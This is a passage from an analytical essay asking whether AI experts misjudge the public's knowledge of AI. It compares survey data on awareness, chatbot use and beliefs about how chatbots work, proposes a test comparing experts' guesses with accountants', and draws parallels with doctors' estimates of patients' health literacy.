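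| Stories favoured by | Own side had heard | Other side had heard | Own side said "common knowledge" | Other side said "common knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, pro-democracy | 94% | 73% | 71% | 39% |
| Hong Kong, pro-establishment | 95% | 71% | 69% | 29% |
| US Democrats | 71% | 49% | 27% | 25% |
| US Republicans | 68% | 38% | 29% | 18% |

In Hong Kong, people on both sides usually said their own side's stories were common knowledge, although more than a quarter of their opponents hadn't heard of them. Beattie and Beattie write in their abstract that partisans on both sides overestimate how familiar their stories are to opponents. However, they report that US Democrats didn't show this tendency, because Democrats were hardly more likely than Republicans to call Democratic stories common knowledge.

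The Republican result is also weaker than it looks. Only people who had heard of a story could call it common knowledge, so the side that had heard of more stories had more chances to do so. Among participants who knew a given Republican story, Republicans called it common knowledge 43% of the time and Democrats 48%. In Hong Kong, the same calculation still shows a large difference. Among participants who knew a given pro-democracy story, supporters of the movement called it common knowledge 76% of the time and opponents 53%.

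The Hong Kong result therefore fits the idea that people mistake their own side's news for everyone's news, but the American result gives it little support. American partisans may be more aware that the other side watches different programmes. The study also can't separate the effect of knowing a story from the effect of having friends who know it, since either would make people think everyone knows it.

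### Offices and feeds

Pew directly measured how much AI experts' use of chatbots differs from the public's. None of the sampling studies tested AI experts, so the claim that they judge the public by their colleagues is an inference. The 40 colleagues and 10 outsiders in the example are invented. An engineer with a large family and many friends outside technology might have a much better sample.

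Where experts live probably makes their samples less representative of the public. Many AI companies are in San Francisco, so their employees may have neighbours and friends who also work on AI. But living there also exposes them to critics. Axios (2026) reports in *The three realities of AI* that protests against AI are becoming more common in the city.

Social media could widen an expert's sample of the public or narrow it further, depending on whom they follow. In *Does Social Sampling Differ Between Online and Offline Contacts?*, Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2022) asked 138 British people which of two holiday destinations attracted more visitors, and then which of their contacts had been to each. For 36% of participants, the best explanation of their answers was that they searched their memory of contacts according to whether they knew them online or in person.

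In later research by the same team, participants gave online contacts less weight than offline ones. Hecht, Pachur and Schulze (2024), in *People Discount Digital Social Information in Social Sampling*, conclude that people do this even though they often see biased information on social media. If AI experts do the same, their office colleagues may distort their estimates more than their feeds do. The distinction is less clear for people who also follow their colleagues online and discuss posts with them at lunch.

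### People who use different AI

Experts and the public may also have seen AI do quite different things. In a post on X in April 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, argued that a gap was growing in how well people understood what AI could do, and he gave two reasons for it.

One reason for the gap between how experts and the public saw AI was that many people had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before and still judged AI by it. They shared videos of its mistakes, such as a voice assistant failing to work out whether to drive or walk to a car wash. But the newest paid systems could work for an hour on their own and reorganise an entire program. Employees of AI companies may also use models that nobody outside the company has tried, which would widen the gap.

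Karpathy's other reason was that the biggest improvements were in technical work such as programming and mathematics, so paying for a better model wouldn't close the gap for everyone. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct results, and a computer can check whether a program passes a test more easily than whether an essay is good. Karpathy added that companies also concentrate on programming because business customers will pay a lot for it. Someone who pays $200 a month and mainly wants help with letters might therefore notice little of the progress that amazes a programmer.

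The Pew survey offers some support for the idea that experts get more out of AI. Among people who had used a chatbot, 61% of the experts but only 33% of the public found it extremely or very helpful. But the survey, reported by McClain and colleagues, dates from 2024, before the systems that impressed Karpathy existed, and its figures don't show whether the difference came from better models, different tasks or more skill. Skill may well matter, since a report by the AI company Anthropic, cited by Axios, found that experienced users attempted harder tasks and succeeded more often. However, people who do well with AI may also be more likely to keep using it.

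Karpathy wrote that he was judging by his own timeline, but people who post about AI, whether to praise or mock it, are unlikely to represent the many who say nothing. He is also an unusual user, since he has said he spends 16 hours a day directing AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. His account may still be right about why people disagree, but it doesn't show how many people are in each group or whether experts misjudge them.

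If he is right, unequal access could lead experts into both kinds of error. A programmer who watches AI write software every day may forget that most people have never seen this, and may skip the explanation they need. The same programmer may never use the free voice assistant, and so may not realise how well its users know its real faults, such as its answer about the car wash.

Karpathy's account also leaves out people who know what AI can do and dislike it anyway. Axios describes three camps: "power users" run AI agents around the clock, "doubters" still think of AI as unreliable chatbots, and "resisters" understand the technology and reject it. As evidence of resisters, the article cites protests against new data centres and technically skilled workers' fears that AI will make them obsolete. It gives no figures on the size of any camp, and it quotes Karpathy's post as support, so it doesn't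 independently confirm what he says about doubters.

An expert who assumes every critic is a doubter will expect a demonstration of the latest model to persuade them. The demonstration could easily make a resister more opposed, such as an engineer who already uses that model and fears losing their job to it.

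## What does the public know about AI?

Experts can learn what the public knows about AI from surveys rather than from the people around them. By early 2026, nearly all American adults had heard of AI, and about half said they used chatbots. Far fewer could pick out a correct description of how a chatbot produces an answer, although most knew that its answers can be wrong. These figures can shift by tens of percentage points depending on how a question is worded or who is asked.

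### Hearing about AI

Pew has asked Americans since December 2022 how much they have heard or read about AI. In the first survey, 26% said "a lot", 59% said "a little" and 15% had heard nothing. In February 2026, 48% of the 5,119 adults surveyed said "a lot", 48% said "a little" and 3% had heard nothing (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

The share who had heard a lot barely changed in the last eight months of that period. Awareness of chatbots started lower and was still rising. The share of adults who had heard at least a little about "chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot" rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87% in February 2026.

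Older and poorer people were less likely to have heard of chatbots. Among adults aged 65 and over, 30% hadn't heard of them, compared with 5% of those under 30. The figure was 20% for people on lower incomes and 4% for those on higher ones. An engineer who assumes that everyone has heard of ChatGPT will therefore be wrong quite often about older adults.

People who say they have "heard of" an AI product may also know very little about it. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by an American advocacy group, asked 2,076 registered voters in February 2025 how familiar they were with specific chatbots. Although 81% had heard of ChatGPT, only 27% called themselves familiar with it, and 32% had heard of it but didn't know much. 57% had never heard of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had dominated AI news a few weeks earlier.

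Pew's 2026 survey also asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, and 7% images and videos. Fewer than one person in 200 mentioned AI agents. Each person gave only one answer, so people who didn't mention agents may still have heard of them. But when someone who directs agents all day, as Karpathy does, says "AI", they probably picture something very different from what their listeners picture.

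### Using AI

In the same Pew survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. ChatGPT was by far the most popular. 44% of adults used it, compared with 6% for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The engineer in the last section guessed 85% based on their contacts, which would still be 36 points too high.

Chatbot use rose from 33% in Pew's August 2024 survey to 49% in 2026, but the real increase may have been larger. In 2024 Pew asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, which would include someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up. In 2026 it asked whether they *ever use* one, and that person would probably say no.

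Other pollsters get very different results by asking about AI in general. The table compares Pew's figure for people who don't use chatbots with figures for people who don't use AI, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) and NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

| Pollster | Date | What people don't use | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | AI | 16% |
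| YouGov | April 2026 | AI tools | 31% |
| NORC | November 2025 | AI in everyday life | 38% |
| Pew | February 2026 | Chatbots | 51% |

Part of the spread comes from people who use AI but not chatbots. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults must read AI summaries without using a chatbot. Another 10% weren't sure whether they had read one, so some people can't say whether they use AI.

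Different samples probably explain some of the rest. Results from British surveys can vary widely with the sample. The 2025 wave of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute survey found that 40% of the British public had used a large language model. A 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC found that 58% had. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 92.7% had.

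Enock and Margetts recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They matched the sample to the British population by age, gender and region, but 59% of participants had a university degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. About 68% of the sample used a language model at least weekly, compared with 35% in the Ipsos study. People who sign up for a website like Prolific are likely to be comfortable with new software, and matching by age, gender and region doesn't correct for that.

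The two surveys differ by about 35 percentage points on how many people have ever used a language model, and the Ipsos figure is probably the better estimate for the whole population. Use is much lower worldwide. Enock and Margetts cite an estimate that 17.8% of working-age people were using generative AI, which produces text or images, by early 2026.

### How people think chatbots work

In the Searchlight poll of August 2025, 28% of American adults knew that a chatbot answers by guessing which words should come next. More of them (45%) thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, according to the reanalysis in *How do people think AI works?*. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

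People did somewhat better when asked how AI systems learn to write, with 39% choosing the correct answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules for how to write, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

These mistakes are consistent with one another. In most software people have used, somebody wrote the instructions or entered the data, so it's reasonable to suppose that a chatbot's answers were also put there in advance. Eom and colleagues found signs of the same belief two months later, when 41.5% of American adults agreed that generative AI "can only do what humans tell them to do" and 33.3% disagreed. In the Searchlight poll, older people were especially likely to think that programmers had written the rules, and the youngest adults were the most likely to answer correctly.

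Frequent users did better than non-users on how AI learns but not on how it answers, and 44% of them chose the database explanation. They were also no better at defining "hallucination", which 49% of users and 52% of non-users got right, a gap too small to mean much in a poll with a margin of error of 3.2 points. It isn't surprising that using a chatbot teaches people little about how it answers, since they type a question and get a reply whichever explanation is right.

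### Is "looking it up" wrong?

The most popular answer has become harder to mark wrong because many chatbots can now search the web. When one does, the language model writes a search query, and the surrounding software fetches pages and adds their text to the model's input. The model then writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, as usual. A person who has watched a chatbot list the websites it is reading could reasonably say that it looked something up.

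*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains the difficulty by distinguishing a trained model from the product built around it. The model on its own predicts what comes next. The product may also have a search tool, stored notes about the user and filters on what it can write. Lin considers "just autocomplete" itself a misconception, because it describes only how developers first trained the model. The poll's correct answer is true of every reply a chatbot writes, but it doesn't fully describe what a modern chatbot does.

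Even so, a chatbot with a search tool doesn't look up "the exact answer in a database". It composes an answer from what it found, and it may misread a page or add something that wasn't there. Lin also cites research showing that users confuse generating text with searching for it. The 45% probably includes both people who have this wrong and people who were thinking of web search and chose the closest option. The poll doesn't show how many belong to each group.

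A more careful question could separate them. In one quiz item from *PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts research on the inner workings of AI for non-experts, a chatbot that can't search the web or use any other lookup tool gives a correct answer, and the quiz taker has to say how. Someone who still says it looked up a stored fact has clearly misunderstood.

### Knowing that chatbots make things up

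Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much, because they imagine those answers are verified facts. The Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. The researchers asked people whether they agreed with several statements about AI's mistakes, including the statement from the first section about AI connected to the internet.

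| Statement | Right | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definitive answer from AI might still be wrong (true) | 74.4% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| AI connected to the internet never makes things up (false) | 67.6% | 23.7% | 8.6% |
| AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question (true) | 65.6% | 25.2% | 9.3% |
| A well-written prompt always gets the truth (false) | 50.9% | 31.1% | 18.0% |
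| AI makes things up only when someone misuses it (false) | 48.7% | 36.4% | 14.9% |

Only 8.6% thought that an AI connected to the internet would never make things up. If the two surveys describe the same public, these people would be less than a fifth of the 45% who believed in the database, even if all of them believed in it. So most people who have the mechanism wrong must at least be unsure that a connected chatbot is always right.

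People may have learned from experience that chatbots hallucinate. In the sample, 53.3% said they had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. People seem less sure about *when* chatbots fail. Nearly a fifth thought that a well-written prompt would always get the truth, and almost a third didn't take a side. Experts who want to warn people about hallucinations may therefore be able to spend less time explaining that they happen and more time explaining that good prompts don't prevent them.

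### What people think AI can do

Anthropic (2026) published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey for which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents rated AI's current ability to do each of 14 workplace tasks. For research, 75% said AI was as good as humans or better. The lowest figure, for service and support, was 44%.

These results count against the idea that most people still think of AI as a toy that gets everything wrong, but they don't show how much people know about the newest systems. "Research" could mean comparing washing machines or running a laboratory, so someone who has only used a free chatbot to compare washing machines could honestly say that AI does research as well as a person. An AI company also has an interest in how capable the public thinks AI is, although YouGov did the fieldwork.

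Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a report on a survey with Bentley University, seems to point the other way. It reports that Americans rate AI as worse than people at every task the survey covered in both 2023 and 2026, including driving a car and giving medical advice. Over that time, the share rating AI as worse fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of this shift was towards rating AI as about as good as people, not better.

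The two surveys may not conflict as much as they seem to. Suppose 40% of people think AI is worse than humans at some task, 40% think it is about the same, and 20% think it is better. Anthropic would report that 60% consider AI as good as humans or better. Someone comparing only "worse" with "better" would report that the public thinks AI is worse, by two to one. The tasks also differ, and people may set a higher standard for a driver or a doctor than for an office assistant.

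Many people don't know how good AI is. In April 2026, YouGov asked 1,082 American citizens whether they would do better or worse than a chatbot at picking stocks. The most common answer was "not sure", at 36%, while 35% thought they would do worse and 16% thought they would do better. When asked about predicting the winners of national elections, 30% weren't sure and the rest were divided fairly evenly.

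It is hard to say how many of these beliefs are correct. Whether AI is as good as a human at data analysis depends on which AI, which human and which data, and the answer can change within months. A question about what a chatbot does when it answers does have a right answer, even if pollsters struggle to word the question. Surveys of perceived capability are therefore useful for testing whether experts know what the public believes, but much less useful for testing whether they know how much the public understands.

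### Feeling knowledgeable

Many surveys ask people to rate their own knowledge, which is quicker than testing it. *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI* (Uchida, 2025) reports on a Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. In the survey, 98% had seen or heard something about AI in the past year, but only 8% called themselves very knowledgeable about it. Among those who used AI, the figure was 13%.

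If "somewhat knowledgeable" counts too, 60% of adults were knowledgeable about AI in 2025 and 68% in June 2026, according to Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026). An expert could cite the same surveys to argue either that hardly anyone understands AI or that most people do.

People judge their own knowledge of AI by different standards. One person may feel somewhat knowledgeable because they can get ChatGPT to write a cover letter, while another who has read about neural networks may feel ignorant compared with their colleagues. Confidence may also affect the answers. In Pew's survey, 55% of men and 41% of women said they had heard a lot about AI, although nearly equal shares used chatbots (50% and 47%). Men were more likely to use chatbots daily, so they may have heard more about AI, but they may also be more willing to say so.

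### Lucky guesses

Tests of knowledge have a different problem, because people who don't know an answer can guess it. The Searchlight question about how a chatbot answers had four options. If everyone who didn't know had picked one at random, a quarter of them would have been right by luck. With k as the share who really knew,

0.28 = k + (1 − k) / 4,

which gives k = 0.04. On that assumption, only 4% of adults knew how a chatbot produces an answer.

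That assumption can't be right, because random guessers would have chosen the human in the background as often as any other answer, and only 6% of people chose it. So at most 24% of the sample were guessing blindly, which would have added at most 6 points to the correct answers and would put the true figure at 22% or more. But if people ruled out the human and guessed among the other three answers, lucky guesses could account for as many as 21 points, matching the 21% who chose the script, and the true figure could be as low as 7%.

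Some people who understand prediction may also have chosen the database answer because they were thinking of web search, which would push the estimate of how many people understand prediction back up. The 28% is still the natural number to compare with an expert's guess of how many people *chose* the prediction answer, but it is a poor measure of how many could explain it.

The format of a question can also hide ignorance. The four answers in the Searchlight poll add up to 100%, so the results include no one who said they didn't know. In the Wisconsin survey, between a fifth and a third of people chose the middle option on most of the statements about AI's mistakes. Some of them probably didn't know, and in the Searchlight poll they would have had to choose one of the four answers.

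### How quickly the numbers go out of date

NORC found that the share of Americans who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 42% in August and 38% in November. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% used AI to research topics in March 2026, up from 37% in April 2025. In Annenberg's surveys, however, the share who never use AI rose from 16% to 21% between early spring and summer 2026. Some of that increase may be noise, since each sample had only about 1,300 people.

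Pew's figure for chatbot use rose by 16 points in 18 months, or almost a point a month. At that rate, an expert who memorised the latest figure would be five points too low in less than six months. An engineer who still remembers that a third of Americans have used a chatbot is already underestimating the public. This kind of error comes from old data rather than from the expert's own knowledge or friends. The curse of knowledge has the opposite effect, because it leads experts to overestimate the public.

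People's understanding of chatbots may change more slowly than their use of them. If using a chatbot doesn't teach people how it produces answers, the number of users can rise without more people understanding this. Researchers can only check this by asking the same question again, and by then chatbots may have changed so much that the original answer options no longer describe how they work.

Pew's 2026 figures have a margin of error of 1.6 points, which accounts only for chance in who was sampled. Pew calculates a response rate of 3%, after allowing for everyone who declined to join its panel, dropped out or didn't answer. It adjusts the results to match the population on age, education, how often people use the internet and much else. But if people who agree to join a survey panel are more curious about new technology than others of the same age and education, the true figures for awareness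 and use would be somewhat lower.

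## Do AI experts get the public's knowledge wrong?

With figures like these, researchers could test AI experts directly by asking them to estimate what the public knows. The closest existing surveys cover contact with AI or opinions of it, rather than knowledge. They give some reason to think experts misjudge the public, but they don't show how large the error is or whether expertise causes it.

In its 2024 surveys, Pew asked 1,013 AI experts how often people in the United States interact with AI, and 79% answered "almost constantly" or "several times a day". When Pew asked members of the public how often they themselves interact with AI, only 27% gave one of those answers. Another 30% said about once a day or several times a week, and 43% said less often (McClain et al.).

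The two percentages alone don't show that experts greatly overestimate how much contact the public has with AI, or how much the public knows about it, though they may give that impression.

### Who counted as an expert

Pew's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so the sample could include an ethicist who has never trained a model. It excluded engineers who build models but never publish or speak at conferences.

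Pew weighted the public's answers to match the American population. It had no reliable figures on who works in AI, so it left the experts' answers unweighted. The 79% describes the experts who responded, and the figure for everyone who works on AI could be higher or lower. The public answered in one week of August 2024 and the experts between mid-August and the end of October. That gap is too short to explain much of the difference.

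### What the 79% measures

The 79% is the share of experts who gave a particular answer, not their estimate of a share of the public, so subtracting 27 from 79 does not show that the experts were 52 points too high.

Suppose every expert thinks 55% of adults interact with AI several times a day. If Pew asked them how often "people in the US" interact with AI, they might all answer "several times a day", because they think most people do. Pew would then report 100% for the experts and 27% for the public. Those figures are 73 points apart, but each expert's estimate would be only 28 points too high.

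The median adult reported interacting with AI about once a day or several times a week. An expert who answered "several times a day" with a typical adult in mind therefore guessed too high, at least by the adults' own account. An expert who was thinking of the average number of interactions may have been right with that answer, because a minority of very heavy users could pull the average up.

The adults' own account of their AI use may also be wrong. Many people use AI without recognising it, for example when a bank's software checks a card payment for fraud or a social media site chooses which posts to show first. Some people in Pew's 2026 survey weren't sure whether they had read an AI summary of search results.

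Suppose a woman named Maria unlocks her phone with her face, follows a map app to work and scrolls through a feed at lunch, but tells Pew that she interacts with AI less than once a week. An expert who says that people like Maria interact with AI several times a day is right, and may also know that she doesn't think of these things as AI. If most of the public is like Maria, the 27% measures how often people notice that they're interacting with AI, and the experts may have judged the public correctly.

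They may also mean different things by "interact". Maria might agree that software checks her card payments and still say she doesn't interact with it. That would be a disagreement about a word, and neither side would have misjudged the other.

Pew could have separated these possibilities by asking the experts what percentage of adults would *say* they interact with AI at least several times a day. An answer of 60% would then have been 33 points too high, however much AI Maria really uses.

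### How a news report changed the figure

Pew carefully says only that experts believe the public engages with AI more than people report. *Everyday Americans are much more pessimistic about AI than the experts*, an article on the website of the Seattle television station KIRO 7, reported that nearly 80% of experts believed people use AI "almost constantly", while just 27% of non-experts said this was true of them. The article left out "several times a day" from both figures, which makes the experts sound much more out of touch. It also gave the number of experts as "nearly 100", about a tenth of the real number.

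KIRO 7 concluded from this that experts seem to "grossly overestimate how important AI is to the typical American". But Pew asked how often people interact with AI, and people can interact with something often without considering it important. In May 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week, but only 18% said that AI already heavily influenced their daily routine (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). An expert could correctly guess that most adults use AI every week and still not know how important those adults think it is.

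### Staff at an AI company

In a more recent survey, from August 2026, the AI company Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

According to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the full report, the survey listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do and disagreed mainly about what it would be able to do later.

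If so, this counts against a simple version of Karpathy's argument that many people underestimate AI because they judge it by old, free products. AI engineers speaking to the public could also spend less time on what AI can do today and more on why they expect it to improve so quickly. But agreement between the groups doesn't show that either is right, or that they know the same things. A person can correctly say that AI writes good emails without knowing how it does so or when it fails.

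The researchers may also have made the groups look more alike by leaving out uncertain answers. Depending on the question, between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", and the researchers excluded them from that question's results. These people probably know the least about AI, so the remaining adults would be closer to the staff than the public as a whole is. The survey firm, Morning Consult, also recruited the adults from an online panel that people choose to join, which excludes anyone who doesn't use the internet.

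The 39% also leaves out people who were uncertain. If 12% to 21% of adults didn't know whether AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, only 31% to 34% of everyone asked said that it could. The 39% figure also rose quickly, reaching 44% when Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in September. An employee who guessed 36% could therefore be slightly too high or 8 points too low, depending on the month and on whether uncertain people are counted.

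People who agree about what AI can do may still have very different experiences of using it. Sacher and colleagues found that 26% of adults who used AI at work said it cut the time a task took to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The difference was even larger in predictions about people's own jobs. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least four-fifths of their present job, compared with only 5% of American workers.

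The researchers also checked whether the two groups reason differently about jobs. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Park reports that the researchers therefore attribute the disagreement to different experiences of AI's abilities rather than different theories of how the labour market works. That fits the idea that experts and the public see AI in different settings, but it doesn't show whether experts take this difference into account when they think about the public.

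Anthropic didn't ask its staff what they thought the public expected, so the survey doesn't measure whether they misjudge the public. An employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery might guess that 10% of adults agree, which is 29 points too low, or 80%, which is 41 points too high, and the survey results would still be 91% and 39%.

Comparisons of this kind are much more common than tests of what one group thinks about the other. For example, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how likely academic AI experts and the public think 71 developments are over the next ten years. The public rated "AI will destroy humanity" as more likely than the experts did, and the experts rated "AI will improve our health" as more likely than the public did. The public's average ratings also covered a narrower range, which the paper takes as a sign that experts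 have a more nuanced view. The averages would also bunch together if many people were unsure and chose answers near the middle. In either case, the experts might know exactly which developments the public expects.

### When researchers guessed the public's answer

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI researchers could guess what the public believed. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 825 American adults, in May 2024. They asked how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience (the ability to perceive and feel things from its own point of view) would exist by 2034. They also asked people to guess the median, or middle, answer for each group.

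| Who guessed | Whose answer they guessed | True median | Average guess | Median guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | The public | 30% | 53% | 50% |
| The public | The public | 30% | 44% | 40% |
| AI researchers | AI researchers | 25% | 44% | 50% |
| The public | AI researchers | 25% | 48% | 50% |

On average, the researchers' guesses for the public were 23 points too high. The public's guesses about itself were also too high, by 14 points, so ordinary people shared more than half of the researchers' error. The other 9 points might have something to do with being a researcher. Given how much the guesses varied, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

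The curse of knowledge can't explain the gap, since nobody knows whether AI will have experiences by 2034. The researchers also don't seem to have assumed that everyone agreed with them. Their own median answer was 25%, so relying on their own views should have lowered their guesses.

Another possible explanation is that each group thought the other was readier to believe in conscious AI. In the table, each group guessed about 44% for its own side and a higher figure for the other. The same pattern appeared when Dreksler and colleagues asked other participants for the year by which such a system was 50% likely to exist. The true median was 2050 for both groups, and each group's median guess for its own side was also 2050. But the researchers' median guess for the public was 2040, and the public's median guess for the researchers was 2035. Perhaps the researchers were thinking of news stories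 about people who fall in love with chatbots, while the public remembered the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that a language model had become conscious.

This is evidence that AI researchers can misjudge what the public believes, but it comes from one unusual topic. Dreksler and colleagues say they can't tell whether the errors come from the wording of the question or from something particular to beliefs about conscious AI. Many of the guesses may not have been careful estimates, since three of the four medians were exactly 50%, which is also what we would expect from someone with no idea.

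Guesses of about 50% may also explain why experts did better in *Futures with Digital Minds*, the survey described earlier in which specialists guessed their colleagues' median answer about future public belief. Its AI research and policy experts missed by less than 4 points, but an uninformed guess of 50% would have missed by only 7.5. In the 2024 survey, the same guess would have missed by 20 points for the public and 25 for the researchers.

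*Futures with Digital Minds* also had only 67 participants, 18 of them in AI research and policy. The organisers recruited many through research groups and professional contacts, so some may have known their colleagues' opinions unusually well.

### Designing a direct test

A direct test would also have experts guess other people's answers, but to questions that test knowledge. Researchers would give a representative sample of adults a quiz about AI. They would then show AI experts the same questions and answer options, and ask how many out of 100 adults answered each question correctly.

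Twenty or thirty questions could cover all five kinds of knowledge, from having heard of a product to knowing what a technical term means. Almost everyone should be able to answer some of them and almost no one others, so that an expert who guesses 50% every time scores badly. Researchers also need to be able to mark the answers now. The specialists in *Futures with Digital Minds* broadly expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or flourish, but nobody can say whether the public is wrong about that until such minds exist.

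The test should include things that many people know, such as that a chatbot's confident answer may be false, so that it can show whether experts underestimate the public. It could also include questions about which harms worry people, scored separately because they don't measure knowledge. A few questions about other subjects, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, would show whether AI experts overestimate the public's knowledge in general or only its knowledge of AI.

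Half of the experts should estimate how many adults answered correctly, and the other half how many didn't, because people tend to underestimate the size of whichever group a question names.

The comparison group should be non-experts with a similar education to the AI experts, such as accountants. Researchers could also show half of the accountants the correct answers before they guess, as Tullis and Feder did with their students. This would help separate the effect of knowing an answer from the other effects of being an AI expert.

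Suppose that 35% of adults answer correctly, on average, and the guesses come out as follows. All of these figures are invented.

| Group | Average guess | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants who haven't seen the answers | 42% | |
| Accountants who have seen the answers | 49% | 7 points |
| AI experts | 60% | 11 points |

The experts overestimate the public's knowledge by 25 points. Accountants who haven't seen the answers overestimate it by 7 points, so that part of the error has nothing to do with AI expertise. Seeing the answers adds another 7 points, which is the curse of knowledge. The last 11 points could come from the experts' colleagues and the AI tools they use every day, or from having known the answers for years, which may have a stronger effect than having just seen them.

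**The scoring.** Researchers should report calibration, resolution and the errors on each question, for the accountants as well as the experts.

The comparison between experts and accountants has a further advantage. If E is the experts' average guess for a question, N is the accountants' and K is the true percentage, the difference between their errors is

(E − K) − (N − K) = E − N.

K cancels out when the experts are compared with the accountants. If lucky guesses or poor wording make the measured K too high, the experts will look more or less accurate than they are, but the gap between the two groups will stay the same. For the same reason, the 9-point gap in the 2024 survey is more reliable than the 23-point error. The adults in that survey came from Prolific, so their median answer may not match the whole country's.

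The researchers' guesses about the public in that survey had a standard deviation of about 26 points. If guesses about knowledge vary as much, a study would need about 420 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap on a single question. Averaging over many questions would reduce that number, because some random errors would cancel out. But recruiting experts is hard. Only 6.2% of the researchers invited by Dreksler and colleagues took part, despite a $50 reward. At that rate, getting 420 experts would mean inviting nearly 6,800.

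When so few respond, the experts who take part may be unusually interested in the topic. Someone who often gives public talks might be keener to answer questions about what the public knows, and might also answer them more accurately. The 2024 invitations avoided part of this problem by saying only that the survey was about AI. Researchers should also collect the experts' guesses before publishing the public's results, because experts could otherwise look up the answers or use a chatbot that does.

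Pollsters who already survey both AI experts and the public could start by adding one question to each survey. Pew, for example, could ask its experts what percentage of adults know that a chatbot composes its answers by predicting words, and quiz the public on that fact in the same month.

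## What happened with other sciences and technologies?

Medical researchers have run tests much like the one just described. They measure patients' health literacy (the ability to find, understand and use health information) and ask the patients' doctors or nurses to guess the result. Many of the guesses are wrong, even though these experts talk to the public all day. The evidence from climate science and genetically modified (GM) food is less direct, because researchers rarely asked those experts for checkable estimates. But these cases show expert errors that a quiz might miss, such as knowing what people think but being wrong about why.

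### Doctors and their patients

*The Agreement between Patients' and Healthcare Professionals' Assessment of Patients' Health Literacy* (Voigt-Barbarowicz and Brütt, 2020) reviewed seven studies, six from the United States and one from Belgium. In six of the seven, professionals often overestimated the health literacy of patients who had limited health literacy (22% to 58%, depending on the study). They less often underestimated it in patients whose health literacy was adequate (5% to 29%).

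A doctor with no tendency to overestimate patients could also produce this pattern, so it doesn't prove that doctors expect too much of them. Suppose 30 of a doctor's 100 patients have limited health literacy, and the doctor guesses which 30 by picking at random. The doctor has the total right, but on average only 9 of the 30 picks will be correct. The doctor will then overestimate 21 of the 30 patients with limited literacy (70%) and underestimate 21 of the other 70 (30%).

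Comparing the totals is a better test of whether doctors are too optimistic. The review gives enough detail to do this for five of the studies, which the table lists by lead researcher.

| Study | Patients with limited health literacy, by their own answers | Patients with limited health literacy, in the professionals' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Bass | 41% | 10% |
| Storms | under 40% | 10% |
| Zawilinski | 45% | 34% |
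| Lindau | 35% | 41% |
| Rogers | under 25% | 30% |

The professionals were too optimistic in three studies and slightly too pessimistic in two. The errors in the first two rows are very large. Bass's doctors must have missed at least 31 of every 41 patients who had a problem, even if every patient they flagged had one.

Most of the professionals were also poor at telling which patients needed help. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of ratings agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Lindau's doctors did best, at 0.43. Three other studies found 0.19, 0.09 and 0.03. The 0.03 comes from the Belgian study by Storms, in which doctors put six in ten patients in the right category. This was barely better than chance, because most patients belonged in the top category and the doctors put nearly everyone there.

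These results count against the idea that experts misjudge the public because they rarely meet it. One reason meeting patients doesn't help more may be that patients hide their confusion. In interviews for *Greek medical professionals approaches and understanding of health literacy*, most physicians admitted they might have misjudged a patient, commonly by overestimating them. One said that many people are "very good at hiding whether they understand or not". Another blamed a lack of time after seeing 20 to 40 patients in a day. An AI engineer who gives public talks may have the same trouble, because people who don't understand may still listen politely.

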